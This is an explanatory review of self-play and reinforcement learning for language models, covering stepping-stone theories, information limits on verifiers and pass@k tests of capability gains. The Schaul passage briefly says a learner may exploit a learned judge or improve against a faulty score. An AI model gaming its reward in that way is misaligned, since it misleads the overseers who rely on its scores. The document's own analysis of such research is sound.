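The labels give the factors but not a method for finding them. A solver that sees millions of products with their factors will easily learn that primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and that a product ending in 7 must come from factors ending in 1 and 7 or in 3 and 9. That saves it two bits per problem. For large primes, the remaining digits may look like noise however many examples it sees, because no pattern it can compute in time connects them to the product.

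Finzi and colleagues tested a small-scale version of this situation. Eight steps of rule 30 are easy to compute forwards and, researchers believe, hard to reverse. Their transformers learned the forward direction as well as is theoretically possible but fell short of that limit in reverse, even though a computer can generate unlimited correct examples. In a related test, they hid up to five cells of the starting row and asked the models to predict the row four steps later. The models eventually made the best possible predictions, apparently by considering every combination of the hidden cells, a strategy that the program generating the data never used. But the computing they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. So labels can lead a learner to a new method, provided the method is not too far beyond what it can already compute.

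A moderate gap can even be an advantage. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two orders, either with the moves first and the final position last, or with the position first. The second order is harder because the model has to work out how the game might have reached that position. Models trained on it had higher losses but learned more structure. After further training, they were clearly better than the other models at judging which side had the better position, and about as good at chess puzzles.

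Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to language models in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that a proposer should start with tasks that are only slightly harder to solve than to write, then widen that gap as the solver improves, because tasks with a gap beyond the solver's capacity look like noise. For factoring, that would mean starting with products such as 15 and 77. Whether mastering these brings a solver any closer to factoring a 600-digit number depends on whether there is a usable path from one to the other.

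### Stepping stones

Easier problems can greatly reduce the sampling needed to solve a hard one if they lead up to it in steps. Suppose a theorem's proof needs three unfamiliar ideas, each of which the base model finds in one attempt out of 100. The base model would find all three together about once in a million attempts. But suppose the proposer happens to write a problem that needs only the first idea, then one that adds the second, and finally the theorem itself. If the model can use each idea reliably after training on it, it needs about 100 attempts at each stage, or 300 in all.

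Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They treat every theorem as a point in a graph and link two theorems when any prover of the kind under study has similar chances of proving both. More exactly, the two success rates may differ by at most p/2, where p is the success rate at which a theorem counts as known. The loop starts from a set of theorems with known proofs. In each round it does the following:

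1. It trains the prover on the current set, until the prover's success rate is at least p on all but a share ε of it.
2. From each theorem it samples, the *conjecturer* (Chen and Li's name for the proposer) takes a random step to a linked one.
3. The loop keeps the new theorem if the prover's success rate on it is at least p/2, samples proofs until a checker accepts one, and adds the theorem to the next round's training set.

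A theorem next to a known one always passes the test in step 3, because its success rate is at most p/2 lower. A theorem two links away may start with a success rate of zero, but training on the theorem in between brings it within reach.

How fast the known set grows depends on how well connected the graph is. Chen and Li assume that the graph is infinite and that, for any finite group of theorems, at least a fraction 1/κ of the links from its members lead out of the group. With high probability, the number of theorems known after t rounds is then at least

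$$C \left( \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1 - \frac{1}{2\kappa^2}} \right)^{2t}$$

where C depends on the graph and the starting set. This grows exponentially as long as ε is below 1/(2κ²). If every theorem has three links and the links never form a loop, κ is 3 and the threshold is 5.6%. With a training error of 1%, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% a round.

The theorem depends entirely on the assumption that stepping stones exist, and nobody has shown that the theorems within reach of a language model are linked in this way. One of Chen and Li's own examples, the discrete logarithm problem, shows that easy links may not be enough. In this problem, which is another foundation of cryptography, the solver receives g and h and has to find the exponent z for which gᶻ = h. Anyone who can solve it for h can solve it for h × g by adding 1 to the exponent, so each instance has two very close neighbours.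 But these links form one huge ring, which can have 10⁷⁷ instances when used in cryptography. After t rounds, a conjecturer that started from a single solved instance has moved at most t steps in either direction, so it can cover only a tiny fraction of such a ring in any feasible number of rounds.

Jiang (2026), in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?*, asks what happens if the prover may forget anything that is not in its current training set. The test case is a graph that branches like a tree, with a chain of L links between successive branching points. In the middle of a chain, a conjecturer that sees only nearby theorems and the prover's success rates cannot tell which direction leads to new theorems, so it wanders back and forth and takes about L² steps to cross. If it also remembers which theorem the current one came from and never steps straight back to it, it crosses in L steps.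 The number of theorems at the frontier then doubles every L rounds, while the prover loses at most a fraction ε of them in each round, so growth continues as long as 2(1 − ε)ᴸ is greater than 1.

Jiang's formulas give these error rates for a random walk that stays in place half the time and for the version with memory.

| Links between branching points (L) | Error rate above which forgetting can stall the random walk | Error rate below which one step of memory guarantees growth |
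|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67% | 12.9% |
| 20 | 0.044% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.0018% | 0.69% |

*Replay*, which means training again on earlier problems, helps the version with memory even more. If half of the training set comes from earlier rounds, this version can tolerate an error of at least 50% for any L. The random walk can still stall at the error rates in the table, even with replay.

Jiang proves that the tolerance of every memoryless conjecturer of this local kind shrinks in proportion to 1/L². The class includes simplified versions of the rules that Absolute Zero and R-Zero use to score problems. For the class as a whole, though, the constant in the theorem is so large that the bound excludes nothing until L is close to 10¹⁶. The stalls also require worst-case forgetting, in which the prover loses exactly the wrong things at the wrong moments. Real models forget in less damaging ways, and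 real proposers are not confined to neighbouring problems. In practice, the result shows only that a loop can stop growing because it keeps returning to old problems, even when plenty of others are within reach.

In Chen and Li's model, the conjecturer works from one theorem at a time, so it cannot combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to propose "X implies Z". Mathematicians constantly combine results like this. A graph that allowed it might have far more routes to hard theorems, which would favour self-play.

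### How far the comparison with games holds

Every game of Go ends in a position that the rules can score. No comparable rule scores a legal opinion or a short story, so a loop that practised writing them would have no reliable z to learn from. Proof checkers and interpreters supply such rules for mathematics and programming, so the argument applies to those subjects, but only to them. Liu and colleagues suggest that in healthcare, solutions may even be harder to check than to produce, the reverse of the usual relation.

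Even in mathematics, a checker can accept a valid proof of a theorem that nobody needs, whereas the rules of Go define winning, which is the whole aim of the game. Chen and Li note that conjecturers in earlier systems drifted towards long, artificially complicated statements. They propose favouring theorems that lead into unfamiliar parts of the graph. In an idealised graph made of tight clusters of 1,000 theorems, where each theorem has five links to other clusters, a random walk leaves its cluster on only 0.5% of steps. Their improved conjecturer leaves on about 83% of steps, so it explores more widely, but it still isn't guided by which clusters matter.

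In Go, self-play also provides an equally strong opponent. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about half of its games however good it becomes, which keeps the practice at a useful difficulty. A proposer and a solver do different jobs, so designers have to keep them matched by rewarding problems of suitable difficulty, as Absolute Zero does. Such a reward can't distinguish an instructive problem from a pointless one with the same success rate. But Liu and colleagues argue that the mismatch can be useful, because writing and checking a problem are often easier than solving it. A model can therefore supervise a solver that becomes stronger than itself, then use the improved solver to update the proposer and verifier.

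Perhaps the most serious difference between AlphaZero and a language model is in how they search. AlphaZero can try any legal move, compute the exact position that results and evaluate it with its network. A language model can reason at length or sample many answers, but it has no equally reliable way to score a half-finished argument. Long reasoning may still serve the same purpose as search if it produces better answers than the model would give immediately. Training can then teach the model to reach those answers more directly, so its next round of reasoning can go further.

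The amount of practice may also matter. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, pointed out in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero's roughly five million games were "vastly more" than Lee had played to become a champion. A language model starts with a great deal of human mathematics in its weights, so it might need less practice. Even five million attempts at 10,000 tokens each would total 50 billion tokens, far fewer than a large model processes in pretraining.

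## The case that a self-play loop needs outside information

Some researchers accept that computation can produce new abilities, but still expect a language model that practises alone to stop improving early. Liu and colleagues, for example, argue that most "self-evolving" systems keep producing problems after the first few rounds, but that the new problems contain no more *learnable information*, the reusable structure that epiplexity is meant to measure.

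In the slides for their conference talk, Liu and colleagues write that these loops are not real self-play. They see no Nash equilibrium for the proposer and solver to reach, because the two are not playing a zero-sum game, and they compare the process to a model writing its own curriculum. Acikgoz and colleagues had guessed that Tool-R0 stalled near such an equilibrium. If Liu and colleagues are right, a loop stalls because the solver no longer learns anything from its curriculum.

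### What would keep the loop going

The first of Liu and colleagues' three requirements is to maintain the asymmetry that lets a weak proposer train a stronger solver. As the solver improves, the proposer and verifier must improve too, but most loops do nothing to ensure this. A proposer that falls behind writes problems that are trivial for the solver. One remedy is *back-translation*, in which the improved model takes a good piece of work, such as a program, and writes the problem that it answers. For the verifier, they suggest rewarding reasoning that raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes the need for a separate judge, but someone or something still has to supply the correct answer.

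The second requirement is growing capacity. If the model's size stays fixed, it eventually cannot absorb the structure in richer problems, and the loop drifts back to easy ones. If the length of its reasoning stays fixed, it fails harder problems because its reasoning is cut short, and it learns little from those failures. Liu and colleagues therefore propose adding parameters or reasoning time from round to round. Their mathematical support for this is weak. They show that a larger budget never lengthens the total description of the data, but that total includes both structure and leftover noise, so the structural part could still shrink.

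Liu and colleagues call the third *proactive information seeking*. They argue that a fixed collection of documents is not enough, because the loop keeps training on the same material. The proposer should instead look at what the solver gets wrong, search for relevant sources, and write problems that nobody could solve without them. For example, it might find two documents that contradict each other and ask where they conflict. The researchers admit that this is hard, because the model has to recognise what it does not know and turn that into a search query.

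### Where the outside begins

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data will soon fall behind an improving learner. They want models to go beyond human text by learning from their own actions and the consequences. They object even to expert human judges who score a plan before anyone has tried it, because the learner then can't discover a strategy that the judges undervalue. A grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from a person who ate the cake and reported that it was tasty, not from an expert who graded the recipe.

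"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an AI system that can't test its ideas against the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained on the human thought of five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of three hundred years ago might have used Newton's laws. People moved past each of these ways of thinking by testing them against the world.

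Their main example from mathematics, however, does not involve the physical world. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton count this as experience. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines almost the same arrangement but calls it a closed system. In his example, a model works with a proof checker and a list of conjectures, with no outside input during the run, until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem.

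Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the name *Socratic learning* for a closed system that improves through language alone. He argues that it can master any ability if it meets these conditions:

- **Feedback.** The system's internal scores must be informative and must stay in line with what an outside observer wants. The observer can't step in to correct them, and a learner that corrects its behaviour by a faulty score only gets better at the wrong thing.
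- **Coverage.** The system must keep producing varied enough experience. A score that always ranks good behaviour above bad does not guarantee that the learner will ever find the good behaviour.
- **Scale.** The system needs enough memory and computing.

Schaul judges that no current way of training language models gives good enough feedback for a closed self-play loop. Human preferences match what people want, but collecting them brings in outside information, so the system is no longer closed. A model trained to imitate those preferences can run inside a closed system, but the learner may find ways to exploit that model. He proposes replacing the single judge with many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule, and choosing among the games by whether they help overall.

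Schaul thinks that such a system could go "vastly beyond" its initial knowledge, while Liu and colleagues think that a loop without external interaction is bounded by the information it already has. The two claims are largely compatible if Schaul's is about abilities and theirs is about facts. The remaining disagreement is over what counts as external. Liu and colleagues use the word mainly for documents and interactive worlds, so by their standard Absolute Zero gets nothing from outside, even though Python checks every answer. Silver and Sutton count running the code and observing the result as contact with an environment.

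Sutton and Silver have since taken different approaches. In August 2026, Sutton called the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake", as The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* reported, and described any simulation of the world as "microscopic" beside the real one. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* connects this to the pair's "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any learner or simulator that approximations of it need constant updating. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a learner with no pretraining that learns "in a world built to teach it", which sounds much closer to simulation.

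胡 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, writes that Sutton proposed letting the learner define its subproblems entirely by itself at a conference in July 2026. In his view, the observations and the reward still have to come from outside the learner.

### How much each channel carries

Counting the bits that outside sources supply makes the sources easier to compare. Suppose a company's software library has a function with an arbitrary six-letter name, say "qzhvna". There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, such names, so identifying the right one takes log₂(26⁶) = 28.2 bits. One line of documentation containing the name supplies all 28.2 bits.

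A right-or-wrong verdict can carry at most one bit, but here it carries about a ten-millionth of a bit because the first guess is almost certainly wrong. A model that guesses at random needs 309 million attempts on average, or half that if it never repeats a guess. If it makes 8,000 attempts at the problem during training, it has about a 0.003% chance of succeeding even once. If the verifier also revealed whether the right name came earlier or later in the alphabet than the guess, the model could always find it within 29 guesses.

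The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 training runs on a similar task, in which a model memorises a random number between 1 and N. As predicted, a model told the answer needed a roughly constant number of episodes, while one told only whether it was right needed a number proportional to N.

Real function names are seldom this arbitrary. If the model can narrow the name down to 1,000 plausible English words, it needs only ten bits of information to identify the right one, and it will usually find it within about 1,000 attempts. How much a model can learn from a verifier therefore depends on how much it already knows.

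*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, applies the same counting to whole training runs. A run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each gives the model at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, so the verdicts on them would fit in about 660 kilobytes. To test whether a small add-on could hold this little information, the company trained one on an eight-billion-weight model and left the original weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, an add-on of three million weights did as well as training every weight in the model.

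Yet such training can improve a model greatly within a few hundred steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes this to the relevance of the reward. In pretraining, a model receives information about every token, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, whereas each bit of reward concerns success at the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes a similar point about worked solutions, which carry many more bits than verdicts but do not show which bits matter. A few relevant bits can therefore be enough when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour, though they could not teach it a language from scratch.

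Verdicts also omit much of the information that would help a model fix a near miss. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) notes that when a program fails its tests, the reward doesn't show where or why it failed. If the model can read the interpreter's error message, it may learn the line number and the kind of mistake. In Python, it can also list every name in a library, which would give it "qzhvna" at once. The same interpreter therefore supplies far more information when the model can use it as a tool than when it only returns a verdict.

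Information can also enter a supposedly closed loop through the people who run it. If they train eight versions and keep the one with the best test score, their choice adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this limit for versions that were otherwise independent of the answers. Three bits are too few to specify a function name, but the choice can still affect the score considerably, because the best and worst versions may score very differently.

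The table compares four outside sources by what they can supply.

| Source | Limit on one use | Correctness | Facts | New problem types | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong verifier | One bit | Reliable for whatever it can check | Only those the model can guess | None directly | Rewards a method after the model finds it |
| Tool whose output the model reads | The length of the output | Reliable for computation, less so for search | Whatever the tool can compute or look up | Some, from unexpected results | Lets the model experiment, but seldom explains |
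| Document collection | The length of the passage | As good as the documents | Many, including arbitrary ones | Many, from unfamiliar subjects | Those that someone wrote down |
| Stronger teacher model | The length of its reply | Fallible without a separate check | Those the teacher knows | Can aim them at the solver's weaknesses | Can demonstrate and explain them |

A model may need more than one kind of outside information. A textbook can introduce a proof technique, for instance, but the model still needs a checker to test whether it has used the technique correctly.

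### Do loops stall because they run out of information?

Liu and colleagues looked for the shortage directly, using the three task types from Absolute Zero. To estimate epiplexity, they trained a model on a set of self-written problems and added up, in bits, how much better the trained model predicted each token than it had before learning from that token. Because they passed over the data several times, they used the figure from the pass that gave the shortest total description, and they measured the remaining noise on held-out problems.

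Liu and colleagues compared problems written by different models. Qwen2.5 14B's problems contained more learnable information than the 7B version's, and the newer Qwen3 4B's contained more still. Induction, where the solver infers a program from examples, scored well above the other two tasks. As the solver grew, the measured information first rose and then fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising the data. The fall counts against their advice to increase capacity, unless the problems also become richer.

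They also followed a 3B model through nine rounds of self-play. The table gives the solver's average reward and the epiplexity of the problems, in thousands of bits.

| Round | Induction: reward | Induction: epiplexity | Abduction: reward | Abduction: epiplexity | Deduction: reward | Deduction: epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 76 | 0.15 | 49 | −0.04 | 146 |
| 2 | −0.28 | 77 | 0.57 | 49 | 0.27 | 156 |
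| 3 | −0.27 | 459 | 0.73 | 49 | 0.24 | 149 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 460 | 0.78 | 163 | 0.22 | 157 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 77 | 0.85 | 50 | 0.27 | 45 |
| 6 | −0.20 | 77 | 0.90 | 178 | 0.22 | 45 |
| 7 | −0.19 | 462 | 0.88 | 181 | 0.33 | 152 |
| 8 | −0.19 | 77 | 0.91 | 183 | 0.39 | 152 |
| 9 | −0.15 | 474 | 0.94 | 49 | 0.32 | 160 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that rewards can rise while learnable information fluctuates, so a developer who watches only the rewards may miss a collapse. But their figures don't show a loop running out of information, since epiplexity, a measure of learnable information, was highest in the last round on induction and deduction.

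The fluctuations are also suspiciously regular, because each task's estimate jumps between a low level and a high one with nothing in between. Later passes over the data always raise the estimate, so a tiny change in which pass gives the shortest description could produce such a jump even if the problems had hardly changed. Reporting the chosen pass for every round would help show whether this happened.

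On abduction, the rewards alone are enough to show a problem. Under Absolute Zero's scoring, the solver's average reward of 0.94 means that it got about 96% of the problems right, so they had become too easy to teach it much. Over the same rounds, the proposer's reward fell from −0.15 to −0.46. But epiplexity was at its high level in rounds 6 to 8, when the solver was scoring around 0.9, and at its low level in round 1, just before the solver's largest gain. Rewards are a poor measure of ability when the problems keep changing, though, and the nine-round record contains no scores on a fixed test.

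The data-processing inequality implies that a self-play loop needs outside information to learn new facts, and this argument does not depend on epiplexity. A shortage of information much less clearly explains the plateaus in mathematics and programming. A loop can use Python to correctly check answers indefinitely, and those answers follow from definitions the model already has. Such a loop may stall because its proposer chooses problems badly. It is fair to describe those problems as low in learnable information, but this explains the plateau only if someone can measure the information first and use it to predict the gain.

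The epiplexity estimate does not use benchmark scores, so such a prediction is possible, but it requires training a model on the data. Researchers could train one copy of the model on each of two batches of problems with the same solver success rate but different epiplexity, then compare the copies on a fixed test. Liu and colleagues did not run this comparison or train a loop that met their three requirements. They call their experiments diagnostic and acknowledge that few others have validated epiplexity and that some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

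## Tests of whether a trained model solves what its base could not

The standard test of whether training takes a model past its base compares the two models' pass@k on the same problems. The trained model's lead should disappear as k grows if the model is only more reliable, but part of the lead should remain if it can solve problems its base could not.

Most of these tests were run on models trained with RLVR on problems that people supplied. In self-play, the model also learns from its own samples, but it chooses the problems itself, so results for one method may not hold for the other.

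### How base models catch up

The test in its present form comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem.

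The lists of solved problems show the same thing. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a run of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

One likely cause is that a trained model's attempts resemble one another, so extra attempts add less. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's *temperature*, which makes its choice of tokens more random, until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

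They also tracked one GRPO run on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested the model on 821 similar problems outside the training set. The scores are percentages.

| | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
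| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The fall from 69.1% to 63.9% on new problems is about 43 of the 821 problems, too many to attribute to sampling luck, but most of it came late in training. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three ended with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on these problems, and all six did on MATH500. These results don't fit well with their summary that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k.

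The run used 128 problems per step, so by step 450 it had gone through its 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. The model was apparently overfitting to the training problems, which may explain much of the narrowing. Even so, none of the six algorithms raised pass@256 on the new problems by as much as one point, while pass@1 more than doubled.

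### Self-play under the same test

A self-play loop keeps writing new problems, so it should be less prone to this kind of overfitting. Chae and colleagues ran the pass@k test on Absolute Zero with 3B and 7B programming models, using two programming benchmarks and AIME. As in Yue and colleagues' results, self-play helped at small k and the base models did better at large k, but the drop at large k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues infer that self-play preserves the base model's abilities better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because the proposer keeps the training data varied.

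This inference is weak. A test on a few dozen problems can easily miss a real loss. Even Yue and colleagues' AIME result, with four problems lost and none gained, would not be statistically significant on its own, because four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight. Chae and colleagues' pass@k plots also compare the self-play model only with its base model, not with an RLVR model.

The trained model did not stay ahead at large k, as it should have if the proposer had led the solver to many problems beyond the base model's reach. So the main RLVR finding, a lead that fades as attempts increase, carries over to this loop, but whether the narrowing does is still unknown. Chae and colleagues studied one system at two sizes and note that larger models or other loops may behave differently.

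Newer self-play loops have kept improving for longer. *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a judge along with the proposer and solver, reports gains through all ten rounds, ending above the base model by 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 points on tasks without them. These are average benchmark scores, so the gains could come entirely from solving more reliably what the base model could already solve some of the time. Large-k tests, which allow many attempts per problem, are still scarce for self-play, and there seems to be none since April 2026 that would settle whether these longer runs solve problems the base model could not.

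### Longer training and larger models

The early tests may have stopped too soon. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues compared the ProRL model with its base on puzzles including graph colouring, in which the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On three versions of this puzzle, the trained model solved 96% to 100% of problems at the first attempt, while the base model needed many more attempts.

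| Attempts allowed | Base model, standard version | Base model, hard version | Base model, 15-point version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| 8 | 74% | 46% | 38% |
| 64 | 100% | 82% | 84% |
| 512 | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| 2,048 | not given | 100% | not given |

At 2,048 attempts, there was no evidence that training had put any of the hard problems within reach for the first time. Stopping at 64 attempts would have suggested that it had done so for 18% of them. With 20 points to colour, the base model scored zero at one and two attempts, while the trained model scored 88% and 98%. That difference is enormous in practice, but two failures are very poor evidence that a model can never solve a problem.

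In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion weights on supplied mathematics problems. Early in the run, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening", which would make both sides of the argument right about different stages of training.

The early rise suggests that the model solved problems its base had failed 1,024 times. But the base had only been pretrained and rarely wrote out its reasoning, so the model may have gained a lot just from learning to work at length and finish its answer properly. Tang and colleagues say that training unlocked "dormant" abilities.

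### Combining skills the model already has

Other researchers avoid disputes over old benchmarks by building tasks from known parts. If a model can compute f(x) and g(x) but not f(g(x)), then learning to compute f(g(x)) gives it a new ability in a fairly clear sense, even though it requires no new facts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They used a controlled synthetic setting, so they knew which skills the model had practised.

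*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary problems with checkable answers. It joins two problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second, trains models on these pairs, and tests them on chains of three, which are longer than any they trained on. A 4B model trained this way averaged 69% on the chains, compared with 40% after the same kind of training on single problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Because the models trained on single problems already solved at least 40% of the chains, the gain is in reliability and does not show that the models can solve problems their base models could not.

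Practising the parts separately helps much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each. If combining two skills were no harder than using them one after the other, a model that scored 69% on each should solve about 48% of problems that need both (0.69 × 0.69). In almost all cases, the models failed to generalise to the combined problems. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills more dependably than practice on separate skills improves combined tasks.

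Even practice on combined problems may fail if the model has never seen the steps combined. *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models chains of three to five small algebra problems. Models that had first seen worked examples of two-part chains improved substantially with reinforcement learning. Models that knew the separate steps but had never seen a chain did not improve. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The two studies may differ in how often the model found a correct combination by chance before training, since reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if every attempt fails.

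Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the form of a model's solutions in Countdown, a task where the model must combine several numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. They drew each solution as a tree of operations and tracked which shapes the model mastered. After training, the model could handle problems with more numbers than those it trained on, and tree shapes it had never practised. It learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k alone can't detect this kind of learning, because it measures only whether an answer is right, not how the model built it.

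Researchers supplied the problems in all these experiments, but a self-play loop with a Python interpreter could easily produce similar ones. If the proposer has written two working programs, it can feed the output of one into the other and run them to get the correct answer. So the composition results suggest one kind of intermediate problem that could help self-play take a model beyond what its base could solve, provided the proposer writes such problems in roughly the right order.

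### Tool use and a difference of four questions

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended the test to models that search for information. To answer one of their harder questions, such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", the model must first find the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once, extra attempts help little unless it already knows part of the answer. They therefore varied both the number of attempts, k, and the number of search rounds allowed in each attempt, T, and called the resulting measure PASS@(k,T).

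They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO on 200 questions, half of which needed this kind of sequential search, and trained another to imitate worked examples for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 new sequential questions each model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

| Searches allowed per attempt | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
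| 0 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| 3 | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| 5 | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude from the last row that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do. The trained agent's lead grew with k, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found. On a single attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% to 33.5%.

A lead of four questions is too small to support that conclusion. The two models differed on only six questions, of which reinforcement learning gained five and lost one. If each difference were a coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The scores in the table are also noisy because each comes from a fresh set of attempts. The trained model's score fell from 80 to 78 when its limit rose from two searches to three, even though allowing more searches should never reduce the number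 of questions a model can answer. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier scored 78 with five searches, which would have reduced the lead to one question.

The trained model was ahead at every search limit, so a small real gain is quite possible. But showing that the base model can't answer a question takes far more than 64 attempts. If it answers a question correctly 3% of the time, it has a 14% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Even after 64 failures, its true success rate could be as high as 4.6% (at 95% confidence). The base model's score was also still rising, from 67.5 questions at k = 16 to 77 at k = 64.

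Zhai and colleagues formally define a model's boundary as everything it can solve with unlimited attempts. Since a language model gives every finite answer some positive probability, that definition puts every question inside every model's boundary. They attribute the gain to training that favoured search strategies the base model already used, "without meaningfully enlarging" the set. This is close to what Yue and colleagues call sharpening.

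The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is better supported. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating model missed, and missed one that the imitating model solved. Coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. The worked examples all followed a fixed template, and the imitating model averaged 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the base model. The result is therefore evidence against copying 200 such narrow examples, but little evidence about richer teaching.

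### The 29 problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, broke a model's internal activity down into thousands of recurring patterns, or *features*, and followed the same features through training. The features that grew stronger mostly marked the layout of a solution, such as the start of a new step or the edge of a formula.

Most of the apparent improvement in a short training run by Du and colleagues was in how the model presented its answers. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when they counted only answers in the required format, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when they accepted correct answers in any format. Artificially strengthening the layout features in the base model, without any reinforcement learning, raised its required-format accuracy to 19.2%.

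One test used 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had answered wrongly and its trained version had answered correctly. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. This does not strongly support the sharpening view, because the problems were seldom hard for the base model, which averaged 23.5% on a single attempt and 60% within four. Its most probable answer to them just happened to be wrong. The test shows where the gains from a short training run came from, but it could hardly have revealed a new ability.

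Much longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy in any format was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Their confidence intervals for similar tests imply about 120 questions, so the gain would be about 13 questions. The gain apparently comes from a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and they report no pass@k for it. The model may only have become more reliable on problems that its base could already solve, so the gain does not conflict with the 29-problem result.

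### What pass@k can get wrong

At large k, pass@k rewards variety as well as ability, which can favour the base model. Suppose neither model can solve a problem whose answer is a whole number. The base model guesses evenly among 100 plausible numbers, including the right one, while the trained model keeps repeating three wrong ones. In 128 attempts, the base model has a 72% chance of guessing the right number at least once, while the trained model has no chance.

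Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model could occasionally guess the answer without reasoning, and the curves on the other 18 looked much the same. They also read the successful attempts at the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Some successes at large k are therefore spurious for both models, but the sample is too small to tell which model benefits more.

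Even people who read the solutions can miss errors. Yue and colleagues print a base-model solution to one AIME problem as an example of correct reasoning. The problem gives the numbers of residents who own a ring (195), golf clubs (367), a spade (562) and candy (900), along with how many own exactly two or three of these, and asks how many own all four. After two failed starts, the model finds a valid formula. It then adds the four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and computes 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The base model can find the right method, but in this attempt it reached the answer partly by luck.

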